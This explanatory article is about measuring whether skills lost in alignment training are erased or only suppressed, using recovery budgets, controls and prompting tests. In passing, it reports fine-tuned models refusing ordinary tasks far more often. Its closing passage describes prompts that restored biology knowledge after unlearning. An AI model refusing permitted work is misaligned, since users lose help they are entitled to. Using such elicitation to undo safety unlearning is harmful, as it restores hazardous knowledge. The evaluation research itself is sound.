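# How to tell whether a capability lost in alignment training is gone or only suppressed

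## The alignment tax and the difference between a lost skill and a suppressed one

Companies usually train language models in two stages. The first teaches the model to predict text. The second, alignment training, teaches it to behave as its developers want, such as by following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Alignment training often lowers the model's scores on skills it had before, such as translating from French or answering questions about a passage, and researchers call this drop the alignment tax. The training may have destroyed whatever in the model produced the right answers, or left it intact but made it harder to bring into use. How serious the loss is depends on which has happened, because a skill that is still intact may take very little work to recover, while one that was destroyed has to be rebuilt.

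### From pretraining to preference training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is the base model, which has many skills but continues text rather than reliably answering requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which OpenAI's base model GPT-3 was asked, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog and produced more story assignments.

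The adjusting happens in gradient steps. At each step the training program measures the model's error, or loss, on a small batch of examples and works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the step size. Each step uses a batch of fixed size, so the number of steps roughly measures how much training a model has had.

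Fine-tuning continues this process from an existing model, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are demonstrations, each pairing a request with the answer the developers want. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, and makes the answer a judge chose more likely relative to the one the judge rejected.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked several model answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting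 too far from its starting point. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

Alignment training uses far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 model used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the reinforcement learning run for the InstructGPT model of the same size used 60. But a short training run can still do a lot of damage, so this ratio doesn't show whether a lost capability was erased or only suppressed.

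### The tax as a difference of scores

The usual definition is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre the weights before alignment and θ_safe the weights after it. A positive number means that the model got worse.

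The phrase "alignment tax" predates the formula. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's page on the term still defines it broadly, as any disadvantage of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one, including extra developer time and computing power.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, already used the term in the narrower sense of a loss of performance, and tried to measure that loss. Its main intervention was only a prompt, about 4,600 words of example conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, placed before every question. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt and the two largest did better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction,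 models of all sizes did slightly worse.

Askell and colleagues also used a technique they called context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to behave without the prompt as the original model behaved with it. This too slightly lowered performance on Lambada. The two small losses look alike on a chart, but deleting the prompt undoes the first, because the weights never changed. The second loss is in the weights, and its size doesn't indicate how hard it would be to remove.

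The alignment tax became a practical worry with InstructGPT. After reinforcement learning, the largest model scored below GPT-3 on several public tests. Its score fell from 64.30 to 43.68 on SQuADv2, a reading test, and from 38.92 to 24.16 on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid such losses because they give people a reason to use the unaligned model. They mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which shrank the losses without removing all of them. This shows that a different training run would have kept more of the skill, but not how much of it remained in the model whose scores had already dropped.

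Papers from 2026 still define the tax as the plain difference between scores before and after alignment training. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, average the scores over several benchmarks before they subtract. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model for 180 gradient steps using DPO plus a term that keeps the chosen answers likely, and compared its accuracy before and after on three tasks based on company filings. Accuracy at extracting three fields from a passage fell by only 0.55 points, while accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell by 30 points.

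Studies measure the alignment tax against different reference models. The reference model is the one whose score defines what was lost, and it need not be a base model. Yuan measured from a checkpoint that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and Sun and colleagues applied their method to models that already followed instructions. A tax measured this way excludes any capability lost in earlier training stages.

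The alignment tax has a more serious problem even when everyone agrees on the reference model, because it can't distinguish a lost skill from a suppressed one. Suppose a base model solves 80 of 100 arithmetic problems, and two different alignment runs each produce a model that solves 5. The tax is 75 points in both cases. A tester then fine-tunes each model on ten worked problems and tests it on new ones. Model A solves 80 of 100 again, but model B still solves only 5. Model B reaches 80 only after 10,000 worked problems, as many as a similar model would need if it had never learned arithmetic. The tax doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated only from the scores before and after alignment, which are the same for both models.

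Terminology does not help much in telling lost skills from suppressed ones. Kim and colleagues call their score difference "catastrophic forgetting", the standard name for a neural network's loss of old abilities as it learns new ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reserves that name for erased skills and uses "alignment tax" for suppressed ones. Its sign of catastrophic forgetting is that the base model succeeds at a task where the fine-tuned model completely fails, but model A fits that description nearly as well as model B does. More commonly, "alignment tax" means the entire drop, whatever its cause, and whether the skill is lost or suppressed is a separate question.

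### Available and accessible

Psychologists faced the same problem in studying human memory. Someone who hears a long list of words and then tries to repeat it will leave many out, and the omissions alone do not show whether the words are gone from memory or the person just cannot recall them. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information available if it is still in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test.

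Their experiment used 929 high-school students in and around Toronto. The students heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, with a category name before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". Everyone was told to remember only the words. In the recall test, half the students got a blank sheet with numbered lines and the other half got a sheet listing the category names. Both halves had been treated identically until then, so on average they must have stored the same words, and any difference in recall had to come from the conditions of retrieval. The largest difference appeared on a list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the category names recalled 19.8 more words than those without, roughly 35 against 16.

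A cue can also help a student guess. One who reads "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this with published norms of how often people produce each word when they hear its category. On the 24-word list with the smallest reliable benefit, students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Guessing would have made about 0.16 of those correct, and the actual gain in correct words was more than ten times that. For a similar reason, they did not rely on recognition tests, which ask whether a word was on the list and so show people the word they are supposed to produce. Trying to revive a skill in a language model carries the same risk, since the material used to revive the skill may teach it.

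Recalling a word with a cue shows that it was in storage, but failing to recall it does not show that it was missing. Tulving and Pearlstone thought it entirely possible that stronger cues would have brought back still more words. Recall also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000), reviewing this line of work, cites a 1967 experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list and then recalled it three times in a row. Only about half the words came back all three times.

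*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the distinction applies to language models. In the experiment, a model learned facts about invented people and was then fine-tuned on facts about new ones. Recall of one group of the old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although those facts never appeared in training again, so they must have survived the collapse. Researchers call this spurious forgetting. Recall later declined again, slowly, because changes to individual facts accumulated. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, not alignment training, but it shows that both kinds of loss can occur in one model, and that a test given just after the collapse would have badly overstated the damage.

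### Why recovery needs a budget

A tester can say whether a skill is still available in a language model only after fixing how much effort may go into recovering it. If no effort is allowed, the tester can only look at the default score, and every drop counts as a loss. A tester allowed unlimited effort could retrain the model from the beginning, so practically nothing would count as lost. An informative test sets a limit between these extremes and states it. This limit is called the elicitation budget.

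The effort needed to recover a skill also has to be compared with a baseline. Ten examples may sound like very few, but in Yuan's sorting task the model only has to answer with one of five fixed labels, and a model that had never seen the task might learn it quickly too. Fast recovery would then show that the task is easy to teach, but little about what survived. The natural baseline is a never-learned control, a model that matches the tested one except that it never acquired the skill. A skill is suppressed if the model no longer shows it by default but regains it with much less effort than the control needs to learn it, and lost if regaining it takes about as much effort as learning it for the first time.

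"Lost" and "suppressed" are two ends of a scale, and many cases will fall between them. Suppose model C needs 2,000 worked problems to reach a level of arithmetic that the control needs 10,000 to reach. C fails a test that allows ten examples and passes one that allows 2,000, and it needs four fifths fewer problems than the control. These numbers describe C better than the word "retained", which depends on where we draw the line.

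InstructGPT's results on DROP, a test of reasoning over paragraphs, show how much the answer can change with real models. The table gives scores for the largest models, using the version of InstructGPT whose alignment training had no pretraining text mixed in.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 27.53 | 13.08 | 14.45 |
| With four worked passages | 35.27 | 27.78 | 7.49 |

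The worked passages cut the alignment tax roughly in half. They also raise the aligned model's score slightly above what GPT-3 scored on the question alone, so by that standard the skill is fully back. But the passages help GPT-3 too, and a gap of 7.49 points remains when both models get them. Examples don't always narrow the gap. On QuAC, a test of question answering in conversation, it widened from 8.03 points to 9.38.

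Jan Leike, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, proposed an early alternative to measuring the tax as a drop in score. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he suggested measuring how much extra computation the aligned model needs while answering to match its old performance. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. But the model needs that extra computation again for every question, and the method includes no comparison with a model that never had the skill.

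The budgets in later work are mostly limits on what a tester may give the model or do to it, and they come in several units:

- prompts, meaning text placed before the question, which leaves the weights alone
- fine-tuning examples
- gradient steps, which also allow a direct calculation of relearning savings, the share of the original training that relearning makes unnecessary
- bits, the amount of information the model has to absorb from its examples before the skill returns

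A training budget measured in examples does not convert neatly into one measured in gradient steps. Ten examples repeated for a thousand steps are a tiny budget in examples but a large one in steps, so a model may pass a test that limits examples and fail one that limits steps.

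## Confirming the drop and fixing the test in advance

A recovery test is only worth running if there is a loss to recover from. A small drop in score may be noise, and a large one may come from a scoring program that rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. An average can also hide a loss if the model got worse at some questions and better at others. Once the tester has confirmed a loss, the next step is to decide what would count as recovery and write it down before seeing any results from the recovery test.

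### Counting the answers that changed

The most direct check compares the two models question by question. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, did this for nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after some stage of training. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards. A question that goes from wrong to right counts as backward transfer. As shares of all N questions, the two are

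$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}$$

$$BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

where a_i is 1 if the answer to question i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and each sum counts the questions that meet the condition in braces. The usual alignment tax, accuracy before minus accuracy after, equals F − BT. It comes out at zero whenever the gains match the losses. Harmon and colleagues object to this cancelling because knowing one US president doesn't make up for having forgotten another.

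Their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, show how gains can hide losses. After instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, the model had forgotten 10.8% of the questions and gained 11.4%. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, so comparing accuracy before and after would show no alignment tax. In mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. In "culture" it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%, but that category contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. Across the nine models in the instruction-tuning comparison, forgetting ranged from 6.7% to 13.0%.

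These percentages include a correction for guessing, which matters because most of the tests are multiple choice. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. With four options, every three wrong guesses come with one lucky one on average, so the share of lucky answers at accuracy ā is (1 − ā)/(k − 1). A question can then look forgotten because the model guessed it correctly before training and got it wrong afterwards. They estimate how often this happens and subtract it:

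$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no question goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%, and subtracting the chance term of 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, leaves 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from their formula.) The chance term for backward transfer is the same product, so the correction normally reduces the losses and the gains by the same amount and doesn't affect the overall change in accuracy.

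The correction also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, which can make it too small. Suppose a model knows the same 70% of the questions before and after training and guesses on the same 30% both times. It has forgotten nothing, but about 5.6% of the questions will still go from right to wrong by luck. The formula allows for only 1.7%, so nearly 4% will look like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues compared their measure with a stricter one that keeps only questions on which repeated runs agree, and found similar patterns. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain their larger results, but a corrected figure of 3% or 4% is weak evidence of a loss.

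The amount forgotten also needs a ceiling to compare it with, since a model can't forget what it never knew. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions the model truly knew before training as

$$F_{\text{max}} = \max\!\left(\frac{k\,\bar a^{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1},\, 0\right)$$

For Llama 3.1 8B this was 54.5%, so the 10.8% it forgot amounts to about a fifth of what it had known.

### Telling a drop from noise

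Some answers flip even when nobody has changed the model. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change the model's answer. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of whether a drop exceeds this kind of noise. Like Harmon's method, it counts the questions that went from right to wrong (b) and those that went from wrong to right (c). If the model has not become worse, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often b + c tosses would give at least b heads.

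The same drop in score can be stronger or weaker evidence of a real loss, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose two models each drop by one point on a test of 1,000 questions. The first now misses 15 questions it used to get right, and gets 5 right that it used to miss. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time, so this drop is unlikely to be luck. The second model lost 55 questions and gained 45. A fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so this drop is weaker evidence of a real loss.

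Kübler and colleagues developed the test for methods that make models cheaper to run, such as storing numbers less precisely, and they could detect drops as small as 0.3%. The calculation doesn't depend on why the model changed, so the test works equally well for alignment training. Lucky guesses don't bias it, because in an unchanged model guesses switch from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right.

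A test of this kind can show that a score fell, but finding no drop does not show that the skill survived, because the test may have had too few questions to detect one. In the study of preference training on company filings, Yuan addressed this by repeating the training with eight random seeds and setting a margin of five points in advance. A skill counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely inside that margin. Yuan calculated the interval once across training runs and once across the 160 questions for each task, and required both intervals to pass, along with at least seven of the eight individual runs.

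| Task | Before | After | Change in points | Interval across questions | Preserved within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a passage | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| Writing a structured tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Sorting requests into five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

The tool-call task failed narrowly. Its average drop was inside the margin, but the losses were concentrated in a few questions, which widened the interval. Five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 correct answers lost over the eight runs. On the sorting task, the drop was 17 points with one seed and 45 with another, from the same starting model and data, so one training run isn't enough.

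Yuan concludes that the tax is "real but graded". "Real" can only mean statistically reliable, because Yuan did not try to recover the missing accuracy through prompts or further training. Sorting accuracy rose again during the preference training, from 58.7% at one checkpoint to 63.6% at the end, but this happened within the original run, without a separate budget or a control. The 30-point drop could reflect loss, suppression or both.

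The study also shows that some measurements depend heavily on number format. Yuan trained with the base model's weights stored in a four-bit format, then repeated some measurements with the original 16-bit weights. The reward margin, which measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the chosen answers over the rejected ones, was about 7 in the four-bit format and about 3 at 16 bits. For one type of answer pair, the formats differed by a factor of up to 3.4. Yuan measured accuracy only in the four-bit format, so it is unclear whether the three drops would be the same size at 16 bits. A recovery test should use one format throughout, because a change of format could be mistaken for a recovery.

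### Missing knowledge and changed behaviour

A drop can be far larger than noise and still involve no loss of knowledge. Partway through Yuan's training, accuracy on the extraction task averaged 61.6% over the eight runs when the scorer required an exact match. The models had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and a scorer that accepted both forms gave 98.8%. On the sorting task, 10.6% of the answers at the end of training didn't begin with any of the five permitted labels, but another 25.8% were permitted labels that were wrong for the request, and changing the scorer would not make those correct.

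Harmon and colleagues ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, appeared to have forgotten 21.4% of the questions. They read its answers and found that it was mostly failing to follow the prompt, and sometimes writing random text in several languages. Other models put the correct answer inside code, where the scoring program didn't find it. Coding models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the prompt contained only the question, but much less when it also contained a few worked examples. Harmon and colleagues call the difference "specious forgetting" and warn that even the corrected measure may reflect a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has.

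They therefore gave base models worked examples in most tests, and told instruction-tuned models explicitly how to format the answer. This is a reasonable way to get the best performance from each, but some of the difference between them may come from the prompts.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, built a set of tests around this distinction, using 28 existing benchmarks. They sort the measurements into three groups:

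- CAN covers what the model is able to do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, including how readily it answers, how much it says and how it formats the text.
- HOW covers whether it carries out instructions reliably, for example by producing valid structured output or keeping to a rule set earlier in the conversation.

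One study further trained seven models that already followed instructions on legal or medical material, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on legal material lowered the knowledge scores of Google's Gemma models by 11.3% relative to the originals. The models' willingness to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9%, and their answers became much shorter. Someone using these models would notice the refusals and short answers well before any missing facts. Refusals can also lower a knowledge score, since most benchmarks mark them as wrong.

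DPO changed the models much less than supervised fine-tuning did, with an average decline of 2.71% compared with 12.66% when the amount and mixture of data were matched. It also reversed some of the damage from earlier supervised fine-tuning, which had reduced instruction following in the Llama models by 13.5%. After DPO, the shortfall was 1.7%. But the DPO data contained 126,000 preference pairs, and Thede and colleagues had no control model that had never learned the skill, so the extra training may have retaught the skill rather than uncovered it.

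A low CAN score also doesn't show whether a capability is gone or only suppressed. Thede and colleagues define the CAN group by what a model can do under ideal prompting, but they ran all the models with the same fixed settings rather than tuning them for each model. A decline in CAN makes it less likely that only the model's style changed, so it is a good reason to run a recovery test, but it is measured at a single, fairly low level of elicitation effort.

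Before the recovery test, a tester can read the questions scored correct before alignment training and wrong after it, and sort the failures into refusals, answers the scorer couldn't parse, and answers with the wrong content. The unparsed answers need a better scorer. Refusals and wrong answers go on to the recovery test, and it helps to report them separately because a prompt that stops a model from refusing may not correct its wrong answers.

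### Writing down the criterion

Yuan's tool-call task shows why the criterion has to be fixed before the results are seen. With a margin of six points instead of five, the task would have passed every requirement, and the same data would have supported the claim that the skill was preserved. Either margin is defensible, so a tester who chose between them after seeing the interval would be choosing the conclusion. Yuan had seen pilot results for two of the eight seeds when the plan was frozen, and so also analysed the other six separately, with the same verdicts.

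A recovery test requires six decisions of this kind. The table lists them for an invented case in which preference training lowers a model's score on chemistry questions from 80% to 60%.

| Decision | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Skill | Answering 1,000 four-option chemistry questions that appear nowhere in the material used for recovery |
| Reference model | The model just before preference training, which scores 80% |
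| Target level | 78% |
| Elicitation budget | 100 fine-tuning examples |
| Never-learned control | A matched model that never learned chemistry, which scores 30% |
| Decision rule | Suppressed if reaching the target takes at most a fifth of the examples the control needs; lost if it takes at least four fifths; partly retained if it falls in between |

The target is slightly below the reference score to allow for chance. A model that has fully recovered to a true accuracy of 80% will meet a target of 80% on a fresh sample of 1,000 questions only about half the time, but it will meet a target of 78% about 19 times in 20.

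The fractions in the decision rule are a matter of judgement. One fifth and four fifths leave a wide middle band, which is appropriate because the difference between gone and suppressed is one of degree. Another tester might choose one tenth and nine tenths. The exact fractions matter less than setting the rule before the test and reporting the measurements along with the verdict, so that readers can apply a different rule.

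A tester who tries many prompts or training recipes also needs to choose the best attempt on one set of questions and then score it once on another. Twenty attempts scored on the same questions give twenty chances of reaching 78% by luck.

### The recovery fraction

The target gives a yes-or-no answer. The recovery fraction shows how far the model came, as the share of the lost score that returned within the budget:

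$$R = \frac{s_{\text{budget}} - s_{\text{aligned}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{aligned}}}$$

If the chemistry model rises from 60% to 75% after 100 examples, R is 15/20, or 0.75. The target of 78% corresponds to an R of 0.9. R is 0 if the model regained none of the lost performance and 1 if it regained all of it. R can be negative if the attempt made the model worse, or greater than 1 if the model ended up above the reference.

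The practical reason for confirming the drop first is that the fraction R becomes meaningless when the drop is tiny. The score on Yuan's extraction task fell by 0.55 points, less than one question out of 160. A single extra correct answer would give an R of 1.14, which looks like a complete recovery from a loss that may never have happened.

R also depends on whether the reference model gets the same help. When InstructGPT gets four worked passages on the reading test DROP, R is 1.02 measured against GPT-3's score without the passages, but 0.66 measured against GPT-3's score with them. The chemistry example uses the default score of 80% as its reference. A full report would also give the reference model's score after the same 100 examples.

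R is a difference of averages, so it can hide the same cancelling that Harmon and colleagues found in the tax. A model might now get 150 questions right that it had always got wrong, and still recover none of the ones it forgot. The tester can check for this by counting how many of the forgotten questions the model now answers correctly. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses on a four-option test, so the count needs its own allowance for guessing.

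### Comparing the cost with the saving

Neither the target nor R shows whether the model recovered an old skill or learned a new one. For that the tester needs the never-learned control. Testers can train one separately or use facts that the model has never met, and in either case they measure how much the control needs to reach the same target. The saving is then

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost for the aligned model}}{\text{cost for the control}}$$

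Cost and saving can vary independently, which gives four possible results. The numbers of fine-tuning examples in this table are invented.

| | Large saving over the control | Small saving over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of restoration | Suppressed: 50 examples, where the control needs 5,000 | Lost, but easy to relearn: 50 examples, where the control needs 55 |
| High cost of restoration | Suppressed, but expensive to restore: 1,000 examples, where the control needs 20,000 | Lost: 18,000 examples, where the control needs 20,000 |

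The easy skill at the top right can look suppressed if the tester considers only how little training restores it. Suppose a model once knew which of five department codes to put on each type of request, and alignment training wiped this out completely. Fifty examples bring it back, but a model that never knew the codes learns them from 55, so the skill returned quickly because it is easy to learn.

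The opposite mistake is to call a skill lost because 100 examples didn't restore it. In the bottom-left case, restoration takes 1,000 examples but the control needs 20,000, so a great deal must have survived in the weights. The difference between those two numbers determines whether the skill counts as lost or suppressed. Anyone who wants to use the skill again will care more about how many examples it takes to restore it, whatever the explanation.

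When the aligned model still shows part of the skill, the decision rule should specify a comparison over the same range of scores, which is fairer. In the chemistry example, the aligned model starts at 60% and the control at 30%. Suppose the control needs 400 examples to reach 60% and 2,000 to reach 78%, while the aligned model needs 1,500 to get from 60% to 78%. The aligned model then needs 25% fewer examples than the control's full 2,000, but only 6% fewer than the 1,600 the control needed to go from 60% to 78%. Most of the 25% difference comes from chemistry the aligned model never stopped showing, whereas the test is supposed to classify the missing 20 points.

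### Whether enough training restores anything

Any model can learn chemistry from enough examples, so the number of training examples needs an upper limit, which is set by testing a control model that never knew the subject. If the control reaches 78% after 2,000 examples, an aligned model that needs 2,000 or more to reach 78% has done no better, so its success doesn't show whether any of its original ability survived.

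The budget should be far smaller than the number of examples the control needs to learn the skill, and the control should receive the same budget as the aligned model. If 100 examples take the aligned model from 60% to 79% and the control from 30% to 34%, the examples taught very little chemistry to a model that had none, so the aligned model's gain must have come mostly from something it already had. If the control also jumps to 79%, the budget was large enough to teach the skill, and the test cannot separate the two explanations. The tester then has to use fewer examples or harder questions.

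The argument depends on how closely the models match. A control that is smaller than the aligned model, or had less pretraining, may learn slowly for reasons unrelated to chemistry. That would exaggerate the saving and could make a lost skill look suppressed.

### What success and failure show

A successful recovery test is more informative than a failed one, because later experiments with other methods cannot overturn it. If the aligned model reaches 78% within the budget and the control falls well short, the skill was recoverable within that budget. This conclusion could still be undermined if the test questions had leaked into the training examples or the control was a poor match. Success also does not show that the skill was fully intact, since a partly surviving skill may be quick to relearn.

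If the aligned model doesn't reach 78%, the tester has learned that 100 examples, chosen and used in this way, were not enough. Different examples, a better prompt or a different learning rate might work. A tester who gave Harmon and colleagues' programming models only the bare question would have reported forgetting that hadn't happened.

One working method is enough to prove that a skill is recoverable, but proving it lost would mean ruling out every method that takes little effort, including those nobody has invented yet. Testers can strengthen the evidence from a failed attempt by trying several quite different methods, after checking that each can revive a skill they know is present in some other model. They can also keep training past the original budget until the aligned model reaches the target, and see whether it needed about as much training as the control. This is the best available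 evidence of loss, but it covers only the methods they tried, so a verdict of "lost" should name those methods and the budget.

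## Testing recovery with prompts alone

The easiest recovery test changes only the text the model reads. The tester looks for a wording, an instruction or a set of worked examples that brings the missing skill back. Anyone who can send the model a question can run this test, even without access to the weights. Its main weakness is that prompts often fail to bring out skills that researchers know a model has.

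### What to count

A prompt budget has four parts:

- the number of prompts tried, including those that didn't help
- the number of worked examples in each prompt
- the tokens added to each question, since ten long examples give the model more to go on than ten short ones
- the number of samples, meaning separate answers the model gives to the same question

Samples need counting because models usually choose each token partly at random, so one question can get several different answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes drawing several answers and choosing the best among its techniques for bringing out a skill. That is reasonable for a programming task if the tester can run each program and keep one that works. On a multiple-choice test, though, picking out the right answer takes the answer key. A common score called pass@k counts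 a question as solved if at least one of k answers is right. A model that guesses among four options then scores

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k$$

A model that guesses at random on four-option chemistry questions has a 25% chance of being right with one answer and a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten. If a question counts as correct when any of the ten answers is right, a model that knows no chemistry would appear to have recovered it. Scoring only the most common of the ten answers avoids this problem, because that answer is chosen without the answer key.

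### Choosing on some questions and scoring on others

Suppose the aligned chemistry model is right 60% of the time whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 40 prompts on the same 100 questions. If luck varies independently from prompt to prompt, the best of the 40 will score about 70% on average. With 1,000 questions it would score about 63%. Real prompts tend to succeed on the same questions, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this, but the tester can't tell by how much from that score alone. Scoring the winning prompt once on separate questions avoids the inflation.

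*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI, calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in such work. It suggests using two to five questions for informal exploration, 70–80% of the questions for choosing prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. A recovery test needs a larger share for the final score, because telling 78% from 75% takes many questions. In the chemistry example, the tester could choose among prompts on 200 separate questions and keep all 1,000 for the final score. The guidance also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, so readers can see how many prompts they tested.

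### Changing which task the model infers

Rewording a question can only help if the model has the skill but the usual prompt doesn't elicit it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) hypothesize that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model may then apply the wrong skill to a question even though it still has the right one.

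Kotha and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a method they call conjugate prompting, which changes a question so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data but still requires the same skill. In linear regression, for example, a prompt might contain pairs of numbers that follow the rule y = 3x, and the model must predict the next y. A model fine-tuned on a few other rules might wrongly apply one of those instead. To avoid this, the tester multiplies every y in the prompt by ten, which gives y = 30x, a rule that resembles none of them. The tester then divides the model's answer by ten. In the researchers' synthetic experiments, conjugate prompting recovered some of the abilities from pretraining.

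The test for real language models was to translate prompts from English into other languages, since most fine-tuning data is in English. The translated prompts recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and some of the reasoning ability that models had lost during fine-tuning on code.

Translating a question adds no new chemistry, so if the model answers better, the prompt is unlikely to have taught it the answer. But many models are weaker outside English, which can make recovery look incomplete. Suppose the reference model and the aligned model both score 72% on chemistry questions in French. The aligned model has no alignment tax in French, yet its recovery fraction is only 0.6 when measured against the reference model's English score of 80%. Giving both models the translated questions is fairer.

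Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, put the hypothesis into a small mathematical model. It contains two linear rules, w_A for task A and w_B for task B, and a gate that sets how much each contributes. For a question x from task B, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \varepsilon\, w_A^{\top}x + (1-\varepsilon)\, w_B^{\top}x$$

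where ε is the share that goes to the wrong rule. Suppose w_B is exactly right for task B. The error is then ε times the difference between the two rules' predictions, so the squared error grows with ε². If fine-tuning on task A raises ε from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves both rules alone, the squared error on task B becomes 25 times as large. A prompt that brought ε back down to 0.1 would undo the whole loss. Wu and colleagues assume that post-training shifts the gate in this way, so their model illustrates the hypothesis without adding evidence for it.

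Some direct evidence comes from inside language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models worked examples of a task and identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to correct answers. They summed these heads' average outputs to get a "function vector" for the task. Then they fine-tuned the models on a series of other tasks, which lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

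Jiang and colleagues added the original model's HellaSwag vector to the fine-tuned model's internal activity, which raised the score by 7.3 points on average. They tried this at five layers and reported the best result, so the gain may be slightly inflated. In another experiment, they subtracted the vector for the newly trained task, and the HellaSwag score rose from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is stronger evidence because it adds nothing from the original model. They conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones rather than overwriting them.

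### Worked examples can help or hurt

Some of the most detailed measurements of prompting come from research on unlearning, which trains a model to remove chosen knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied two unlearning methods to two models and tried 42 ways of asking the test questions. Seventeen were prompts with five worked examples each, and 25 reworded the question, for example by translating it or turning it into a poem. The worked examples came from other subjects, including law and physics, so they could teach the models very little of the biology that most of the tests covered.

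One Llama model answered 69.6% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 11.7% afterwards. With five chemistry examples in the prompt, it reached 39.6%, a recovery fraction of 0.48. Much of the gain came from the model answering more questions. It answered about one in five without the examples and about three in five with them, while the share of those answers that were right rose from 57% to 64%.

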